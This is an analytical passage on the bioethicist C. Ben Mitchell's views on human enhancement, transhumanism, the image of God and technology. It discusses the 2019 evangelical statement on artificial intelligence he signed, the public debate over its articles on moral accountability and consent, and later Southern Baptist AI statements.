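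Mitchell and his coauthors began their discussion with Kevin Warwick, an engineer who had put electronics in his own body to communicate with computers and called himself the world's first cyborg. Dennis Sullivan, who reviewed their book for the Journal of Markets & Morality, explains that they wanted to test people's intuitions about such cases. They held that every technology carries purposes and values, so nobody should treat one as worth having for its own sake. They recommended "responsible technological stewardship", in which people answer to God and to future generations for what they build. Borrowing the words of the political scientist Steven Monsma, they warned that people who set out to master their own fate descend into slavery.

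The authors compared three worldviews. They argued that philosophical naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, reduces people to machines and gives little support to human dignity or moral responsibility. They rejected environmental biocentrism because it recognises no fundamental difference between human beings and other living things. They concluded that Christian theism gives human beings a high value because God made them in his image. Sullivan connects biocentrism with the philosopher Peter Singer, who considers it wrong to value humans above animals simply for being human. The connection is weak because Singer bases moral concern on the capacity to suffer, which a forest lacks. A naturalist could base human dignity on reason or self-awareness, though Mitchell would object that this leaves out embryos and people with advanced dementia.

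Sullivan considered the chapter on enhancement perhaps the strongest part of the book. The authors traced medicine's aims of treating disease and relieving suffering to the Hippocratic tradition. They defined enhancement as improving form or function beyond what good health requires. They conceded that the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw, but feared a society that spent vast sums on improvements for the privileged while poor people lacked clean water and housing. They also argued that only union with God, in a resurrected body, can satisfy the hunger that drives people to seek enhancement.

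Much of this was probably Pellegrino's work. The chapter shares its title with an essay by Pellegrino (2004), *Biotechnology, Human Enhancement, and the Ends of Medicine*, which CBHD published in its periodical. Pellegrino defined enhancement as an intervention that goes beyond the traditional ends of medicine. He did not object if a cured patient ended up better off than before. He was concerned about doctors enhancing people who were healthy but dissatisfied. If doctors took on such clients, he argued, sick people would wait longer and research money would move away from disease. Doctors would also face a conflict of interest, because healthy people would pay well for improvements of doubtful value. He gave the example of a team physician, who must choose between an athlete's health and the success of the team that pays his salary.

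Those are good reasons for doctors to be wary. But Pellegrino's definition places enhancement outside medicine, so it cannot show that non-doctors would be wrong to provide it. He recognized this difficulty, writing that enhancement might become a separate field if physicians refused, and he asked what its practitioners would do when dangerous side effects appeared.

*On Human Bioenhancements* (2009), published in *Ethics & Medicine* while Mitchell was its editor, raises another objection, that enhancement makes a culture complicit in its own prejudices. Its examples are American girls who come to hate their bodies because they do not look like Barbie dolls, and Asian girls who have surgery to make their eyes rounder. The objection is strong against procedures that help people fit a prejudiced ideal, but much weaker against, say, a stronger immune system, which is useful whatever other people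 think of it.

Reviewers of the 2007 book mostly shared its outlook. Sullivan, who taught at Cedarville University, a Baptist school in Ohio, wanted more case studies and regretted that the authors had distanced themselves "so stridently" from environmentalists. Only three years earlier, Mitchell had counted Greenpeace members as allies. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner praised the book in an endorsement printed by the publisher, but added that not everyone would share its concerns. He said Mitchell and his colleagues insisted that only a theology of creation and redemption, not secular arguments, could restrain people's enthusiasm for enhancement. If so, Mitchell's secular partners could help him win a vote even though they could not give people a lasting reason for restraint.

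Mitchell presented the same view of medicine to a wider readership in *Christian Bioethics* (2014), written with the physician D. Joy Riley. According to Lifeway Research's *Christian Bioethics*, they wrote each chapter as a dialogue, beginning with the Hippocratic Oath. They held that understanding the goals of medicine requires "a deep theological foundation". In Ethics and Culture's review, *Christian Bioethics*, an academic ethicist praised their expertise but listed the conversational style among the book's least appealing features. The reviewer acknowledged that the style suited the intended readers, pastors and families.

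In *Bioethics and Medicine* (2025), his volume for the series with Thacker, Mitchell argues that bioethics is more than problem-solving by experts. According to the publisher's page, he treats medicine as an ancient profession with a moral heritage that Christians should defend. The chapter on enhancement is called "Beyond Therapy", like the President's Council's report. Mitchell told the Christian Medical & Dental Associations (CMDA) that he had used some chapter titles to highlight books he valued.

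That conversation, CMDA's *C. Ben Mitchell on Bioethics, Conscience, and the Moral Calling of Medicine* (2026), was about ordinary medicine. Mitchell contrasted a contract, under which a doctor owes only what the parties agreed, with a covenant, under which an off-duty doctor would still help someone who collapsed in a grocery store. He complained that patients now arrive with printouts and demand particular drugs, as if the customer were always right. The same reasoning would count against enhancement on demand, because a healthy person who orders a better memory is closer to a customer than to a patient. Like Pellegrino's argument, it limits what doctors should do but doesn't address what engineers may sell.

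### "The Frailties of Embodied Existence"

Transhumanists want much more than a better memory, and some hope to do without the human body. Mitchell answered them in 2022 in a series of short essays from Trinity's Carl F. H. Henry Center. The center's *Can reflection on transhumanism help refine our understanding of the imago Dei?* introduced the series, whose question was whether thinking about transhumanism can clarify what it means for people to bear God's image.

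*The Frailties of Embodied Existence* (Mitchell, 2022) began with Mitchell's father, who was 88 and had dementia. Mitchell was his main carer and knew that he might inherit the same decline. He therefore understood why people want to escape the body's limits, and he conceded much to his "transhumanist friends". He shared their passion for relieving pain and was grateful for technology. He asked why anyone would not want to live forever if that life were healthy and meaningful. He added that this was largely a question for rich countries, since he doubted that suffering migrants long for life extension.

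Leon Kass, whose remark about owning "mule" Mitchell borrowed in 1996, is less favorable to long life. Mitchell listed several questions from an essay by Kass, including whether life could be serious without death and whether beauty and love depend on not lasting, and left them for the reader to consider. Mitchell's own objection to transhumanism does not depend on death being good for people, which makes it easier to accept for anyone who has watched a parent decline.

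Mitchell first objected to the term "biological transhumanism", which Nathan Barczi, the Presbyterian pastor who introduced the series, had used for gene editing, research into ageing, and questions about care at the end of life. Mitchell could not recall the term from transhumanist writing and did not find it in a brief internet search. He called it a category confusion. Many people who want such treatments have never heard of transhumanism, he wrote, and wish to remain human. Transhumanists want to abolish the body's limits, and the prefix "trans" refers to passing into a posthuman condition, in which a being is no longer human in the present sense.

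Barczi had defined his term, so it is not a flaw that other writers do not use it. Mitchell was right, though, that care for the dying has little to do with transhumanism. But Mitchell's narrower definition leaves out some people who call themselves transhumanists and want longer, healthier lives in human bodies. His argument against leaving the body does not apply to them.

Mitchell calls that departure "excarnation", the opposite of incarnation. He argued that transhumanists treat conscious life as the highest good and would change anything else to preserve it, even if people ended up in a virtual world like the one in *The Matrix*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil fits this description. The Aquila Report's *Of Minds and Machines* quotes his prediction that people will base their identity on a "mind file" and that "We will be software, not hardware." Yet Kurzweil still thinks the body is worth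 looking after until something better is available. According to a companion essay from the Henry Center, he takes hundreds of pills a day to keep his present one going.

Mitchell opposed excarnation with his view that the *imago Dei*, or image of God, is a status people have whatever they can or cannot do. "We just are imagers of God, period," he wrote. Theologians have often identified the image instead with abilities such as reason and language, with human relationships, or with a task that God gave humanity. On Mitchell's view, his father did not lose any of God's image as he lost his memory. Mitchell had told Tennant the same thing in 2004.

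He added that one must have a body to bear the image of God. Christians hope for resurrection in a new body, which will still have limits and depend on God, and he took the risen Jesus as the model. In *The Goodness of Creaturely Limitations*, Barczi (2022) reached a similar conclusion through a more practical argument. Barczi observed that real pianists and shortstops learn through physical repetition until the skill becomes second nature, unlike the hero of *The Matrix*, who learns kung fu when his friends load it into his mind.

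Mitchell's added condition, that the image of God requires a body, creates a difficulty for his own theology. Many Christians believe that the dead are with God before the resurrection, while their bodies lie in the grave. They often cite 2 Corinthians 5, the chapter Mitchell drew on, where Paul writes of being away from the body and at home with the Lord. Under Mitchell's condition, it is unclear whether the dead still bear the image during that time. Mitchell could answer that they keep their status because God has promised them new bodies, but he would then have to accept that a person can exist for a time without a body.

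### Self-loathing and the survival of the self

Mitchell ended the essay by accusing transhumanists of "pathological self-loathing", which he inferred from their disgust at the body and its limits. He had made the same charge in his 2017 Norton Lectures. Transhumanists do often speak badly of the human condition. Smith College's *The Debate Over Transhumanism*, which is critical of them, says they "sharply denigrate human capacities" and find nothing intrinsically valuable in being human.

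Still, contempt for a limitation is different from hatred of oneself, and a student can want to know more without self-loathing. Mitchell had already given a kinder explanation when he described his father's illness and asked who in their right mind would not want more of the good things in life. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Bostrom and Savulescu ask whether people must improve themselves only by traditional methods, such as study and training, or may also use science. According to Baptist News Global, the transhumanist James Hughes answers critics of biotechnology with an insult of his own, calling them "bioLuddites" after the English workers who smashed machines.

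Mitchell's last argument is more interesting than the insults. Nobody, he wrote, can consistently want the self to continue and embodied life to end. Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Transhumanists want the self to survive.
2. They also want embodied life to end.
3. A self cannot exist without its body.
4. They therefore want two things that cannot both happen.

Mitchell did not state or defend the third step, and people who hope to upload their minds deny it. They expect a computer to run a person's memories and character after the brain is gone, and they regard the result as the same person. Their view has precedent in philosophy. Fuchs (2016), in *Self across time*, traces one side of the modern debate to John Locke, who connected a person's survival with the continuity of the mind. Philosophers on the other side hold that a person lasts as long as the living organism does. Fuchs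 rejects the split between mind and body and argues that bodily existence is the basis of the self over time.

If Fuchs is right, Mitchell has the premise he needs. He could also point out that a computer might run two copies of the same mind. They could not both be the original person, which suggests that copying a mind is not enough to preserve someone. But even if sound, these arguments would show only that uploaders are mistaken. A man who takes a useless drug to live longer is wrong about the drug, but his wishes are consistent and he does not hate himself.

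The second step is also doubtful. Someone who wants to leave a biological body may expect a robotic or simulated one. Mitchell himself believes that a person can survive a change of body, because he expects the resurrection. A transhumanist could ask why a new body made by engineers would not preserve the self if one from God would. Mitchell would answer that God sustains the person, but that answer depends on faith, and the charge of inconsistency was supposed to follow from the transhumanists' own beliefs.

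### Christians who accept some transhumanist aims

Some Christians accept transhumanist aims without wanting to leave the body, so Mitchell's charge of excarnation does not apply to them. *Theological Anthropology in Christian Transhumanism* begins from the *imago Dei*, as Mitchell does, and its hope is for a redeemed creation rather than "a disembodied heaven". The Christian Transhumanist Association teaches that God's mission includes renewing humanity, and that Christ calls people to join it by working against illness, hunger, oppression, injustice and death. Its members affirm that technology can make people "more human" if they also follow Christ.

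Others accept transhumanism only in part. Patheos' *H+ 2* (2022) describes a theologian boarding the transhumanist train "tentatively", with one foot still on the platform. ISCAST, an Australian Christian organisation concerned with science, published a discussion paper (2025) that treats human nature as "Gift and Task" and directs its criticism at secular transhumanism.

Other contributors to the Henry Center series responded more critically to these Christians than Mitchell did. One argues that people become more like Christ through suffering and death, so Christians may look for cures but should not treat death as merely a problem to solve. Another, Stephen Williams, argues that a posthuman would not bear God's image, because God has not given such a being dominion over the earth or called it to salvation. He also dismisses transhumanism as a "luxurious indulgence" for a privileged few.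 Mitchell had made a similar criticism in 2004, when he called talk of enhancement a luxury while children lived in poverty.

Mitchell is closer to the Christian transhumanists than either of these writers is. He wants to relieve suffering, would welcome a longer healthy life, and, like them, expects to live forever in a body. He disagrees with them about how that will happen. He wrote that people reach their final end with God "not through the instrumentality of technology" but only through resurrection. Christian transhumanists reply that God may do part of this work through people, as he does when a doctor cures a disease.

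## Digital technology and artificial intelligence

Mitchell gave the Norton Lectures at Southern Seminary on 1–2 March 2017, under the title "Homo Sapiens to Homo Deus: Technology as Mastery or Master?" (*homo deus* is Latin for "man as god"). He discussed technologies that alter the body and others that change how people live without altering it. The seminary's *Norton Lectures* page on Southern Equip has recordings of three talks. The first is *Human Beings as Technology Makers*, the second is *The Transition from Makers to Servants of Technology?*, and the third is about bioethics.

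### Highways and smartphones

Mitchell rejected the common view that tools are neutral and that only the people using them do right or wrong. "Technology is not a value-free phenomenon," he said, according to Southern Seminary's own news report, *Reject uncritical approach to technology, Mitchell says at Southern Seminary’s Norton Lectures* (SBTS, 2017).

His example was the Interstate Highway System, which the United States began building in the 1950s. He argued that once the country had the highways, people had to value owning and maintaining a car. He was right about the history, because shops, offices and houses spread out along the new roads, often beyond the reach of buses, and families that had managed without a car came to need one. This did not depend on drivers misusing the roads, so a rule about driving responsibly would not have prevented it.

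That is a good answer to anyone who says that only the user matters, and it doesn't depend on theology. It doesn't show that the highways were a mistake, since they also took people to better jobs and hospitals. It also doesn't show that the values came from the technology itself, because Congress chose to pay for roads, and Americans might have lived differently if it had spent the money on railways. Mitchell's modest conclusion is consistent with both points. He wanted people to ask what form of life they want before they choose or develop a technology, and he feared "that we don't think much about it."

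Mitchell drew his standard for a good form of life from Genesis, which he read as describing humans as "knowers with set limits" and "technologists for survival and subsistence". The first phrase fits God's command that Adam and Eve not eat from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil, and the second fits the hard farming that follows their expulsion from Eden. But the next chapter also mentions Jubal, the ancestor of everyone who plays the harp and pipe, and people don't need music to survive. Other Southern Baptists have since read Genesis more generously. *The Work of Our Hands*, ERLC's guide to AI for churches, treats technology as part of God's command to cultivate the earth. On that reading, a new tool doesn't have to be necessary, though people still answer to God for how they use it.

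Mitchell blamed the wish to escape those limits on self-loathing, a charge he repeated in 2022. He told the students that people are not "just brains on sticks" and warned them against "a new Gnosticism", a reference to the ancient sects that saw the material world as a trap for the spirit.

Mitchell said that smartphones and social media had changed human experience in ways most users did not yet recognise. He cited studies suggesting that distracting technology had left many adults unable to embrace quiet and solitude, and said that early exposure to screens had limited children's speech and cognitive development. He also criticised the "myth of multitasking", which he said had made people less attentive, less efficient and worse at understanding.

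The claim about multitasking has the best support. In laboratory experiments, people who switch between tasks are usually slower and make more mistakes than people who do one at a time. The evidence about children is harder to interpret because much of it comes from observing families, and families that rely heavily on screens may differ in other ways that affect how children learn to talk. Mitchell had also told the students not to treat efficiency as the chief end of life. His complaint that multitasking is inefficient therefore appealed to the multitaskers' own standard, and he would presumably have objected to multitasking even if it were efficient.

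He rejected both refusing technology and expecting it to save society. He recommended technology-free zones for conversation and a slower pace with time for quiet reflection. These habits are sensible but small compared with the problem he had described. A family that keeps phones away from the dinner table still can't decide by itself to live as if the interstate had never been built. His 2004 suggestion that Christians might become "techno Amish" fits the highway example better, because the Amish make such choices as a community.

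The published accounts of the lectures do not mention artificial intelligence. The seminary's report and a second version, *Mitchell* (Sanders, 2017), list the three innovations Mitchell named as information technology, nanotechnology and biotechnology. He also discussed robotics as part of the search for immortality. He may have mentioned AI in passing, but it does not seem to have been one of his main subjects.

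### The statement he signed

Two years later Mitchell signed "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles," which the ERLC released at an event in Washington on 11 April 2019. The ERLC named him as one of the ethicists among the more than 60 signers. According to Strode (2019), in *ERLC’s AI statement voices hope, concern*, Richard Land and Union's president, Samuel Oliver, also signed.

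Mitchell's signature shows that he agreed with the statement, but it isn't evidence that he wrote any of it. Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, led the project. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) credited the wording to unnamed experts in business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology, and a Calvin University library record credits the ERLC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to "ERLC Staff". The statement came out of the ERLC's Research Institute, where Mitchell had been a fellow in 2014. He may have advised on it, but there is no evidence that he did.

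The statement has a preamble and twelve articles. In each article the signers affirm one thing, deny another and cite passages from the Bible. Evangelicals had used this form before, notably in the Chicago Statement on Biblical Inerrancy of 1978. The denial usually rules out a conclusion that someone might draw from the affirmation. In Article 9, for example, the signers affirm that AI has legitimate uses in policing and surveillance, then deny that anyone should use it to "dehumanize, depersonalize, or harm" people. This excludes extreme uses, but a police chief considering facial recognition software would still have to decide what counts as dehumanizing.

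Article 1 applies Mitchell's oldest premise to machines. The signers affirm that God made every human being in his image, and they deny that people should assign technology human "identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". Mitchell's version of the doctrine suits this position because he holds that the image is a status and not an ability. If bearing God's image meant being able to reason or use language, a machine that did both better than most people would be a serious problem for the doctrine, but on his view it changes nothing. The doctrine does not establish whether a machine could be harmed, since animals do not bear God's image either and people can still be cruel to them.

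The signers also deny that anyone should use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion over creation that God gave to humanity alone. A secular critic objected in The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* that AI might one day manage resources or control pollution in ways that benefit everyone. The signers' denial seems to allow that, provided people stay in charge, but it does not settle how much they can delegate before they no longer are.

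In Article 2 the signers say that the development of AI demonstrates human creativity, and deny that its use is "morally neutral". The same critic replied that of course AI is neutral, because it is only a set of computer instructions. That may be true of the instructions, but the denial is about their use, and hardly anyone thinks that every use of a tool is morally equal. Mitchell made a stronger claim in 2017, that a technology can reshape people's lives even when each of them uses it well. At the launch Thacker sounded closer to the view Mitchell had rejected. He said that scripture never condemns a tool as evil, and that "It is human beings that are evil and sinful and broken."

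In Article 4, on medicine, the signers call medical advances from AI expressions of God's "common grace", his kindness to believers and nonbelievers alike. They deny that death and disease can "ultimately be eradicated apart from Jesus Christ". Vaccination eradicated smallpox, so the denial must be about disease as a whole. Mitchell took the same position in his 2022 essay on transhumanism.

The last article, on the future, is the most confident. The signers deny that AI will make people "more or less human" and say they do not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as his image-bearers. Russell Moore, the ERLC's president, sounded less calm in a commission news release, where he said that no issues kept him awake at night like technology and AI. Christians believe that God's plan has survived plagues and wars, so a believer can be sure of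 how history ends and still have reason to worry about what a new technology will do in the next twenty years and to take precautions.

### Who is responsible for a machine's decisions

Article 3 drew the sharpest public argument. The signers affirm that AI can help people reason about moral decisions, but deny that human beings "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI. Their reason is that God will judge only humans, both for what they do and for what their tools do.

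Joshua Swamidass, an evangelical scientist who uses machine learning in medical research, criticised this in the Wall Street Journal (2019). He described a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and endanger its passengers. He argued that if only humans may make moral decisions, the signers seem to oppose letting the car choose, and that this could lead people to ban a technology that saves lives.

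Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, answered him in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019). He said the article was about blame. Engineers who program a car's response to an emergency are responsible for that decision even though they made it in advance, and they are still responsible if they let the car learn its behaviour from masses of data. On this reading, Christians may build self-driving cars but may not blame the car.

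Bartlett's reading fits the wording better, since the signers refer to accountability. But the ERLC had caused some of the confusion by calling self-driving cars a type of "artificial moral agent" in its own guide to the statement, while the signers say that technology "is not a moral agent". Bartlett also conceded that the chain of responsibility is often unclear, especially to consumers. The programmer, the manufacturer and the owner may all have acted reasonably, and a car that learned from data may still do something that none of them foresaw. A court that accepted that a human being is always responsible would still have to decide which person was responsible in that case.

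Swamidass made another objection that Bartlett did not answer. In Article 8 the signers call consent "requisite" for collecting or using personal data, though not sufficient to make the practice right. Swamidass pointed out that researchers can ethically do without informed consent in many cases. He feared a religious barrier to work like his own, which includes predicting which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. This is awkward for Mitchell, who had based his testimony to the Illinois Senate on consent. He could reply that a cloning experiment puts a person's body at risk and a study of old hospital records does not, but the article as quoted does not make that distinction.

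Swamidass also complained that most of the signers were pastors and theologians and almost none were AI experts. Bartlett replied that the signers had said almost nothing about AI technology and had only restated traditional teaching about people and machines. That defense works for Articles 1 and 3 but less well for the articles on policing, data and war, where the right answer depends partly on what the systems do. David Brenner, a friendly reader and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was "less strong on the practical issues". Tripp Parker, an Amazon manager who had signed it, found it "anemic" on how sin affects the work of building AI.

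Swamidass would have preferred the signers to list questions rather than convictions. In *Bring The Questions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he asked what an artificial mind would mean if one ever emerged. He thought the signers had closed that question too early by declaring that "God alone has the power to create life". By contrast, a second defence, Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed*, praised them for making their theological commitments explicit.

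### Later Southern Baptist statements

The main positions of 2019 have lasted. The Convention adopted a resolution on AI in 2023, and on 10 April 2026 its publishing arm, Lifeway, gathered pastors, professors and denominational representatives in Brentwood, Tennessee, to work on guidance for ministers, according to Waggoner (2026) in *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings with AI in Christian ministry*. Thacker was again the main drafter of Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), published that June. In it, he and his colleagues repeat that people, unlike machines, bear God's image. They also repeat that consent is "requisite", though here the consent concerns private information that churches hold about their members.

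Southern Baptists have moved closer to what Mitchell said in 2017 about whether technology is neutral. The Brentwood drafters write that the tools "are not morally neutral" and carry the values of their makers, and they urge ministers to resist "efficiency and convenience at any cost". There is no evidence that they took this view from Mitchell. They are also more practical than the 2019 signers, telling ministers to be open about using AI and never to let it replace counselling or mentoring.

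Yaffee (2026) reports in *'No machine bears the image of God'* that Alabama Baptists also urged elected leaders and developers in November 2026 to make sure that AI does not advance too fast for people to "understand, test, and govern these systems".

### Mitchell's own record on AI

There is no evidence that Mitchell signed or helped write the Brentwood Statement. Lifeway printed no list of signers, and he is not among the thirteen people it thanked.

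Mitchell also has no known remarks of his own on AI from 2022 or later, though he may have made some in a column or podcast. His contribution to the 2024 anniversary issue of *Ethics & Medicine* was "Recollections", and his 2026 interview with the Christian Medical & Dental Associations was about ordinary medicine.

No statement by Mitchell has also turned up on the two questions that most occupy AI safety researchers. These are loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and alignment, the work of making such systems pursue the goals people intend. The closest is the clause about dominion that he signed in 2019, but it concerns people who misuse technology, not systems that act against everyone's wishes.

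Nothing has turned up from Mitchell on how governments should regulate AI, except Article 11 of the statement he signed. Its signers deny that governments or companies should use AI to violate human rights. He did ask Congress for laws on cloning and genetic privacy, but in those cases he had a specific practice he wanted to stop.
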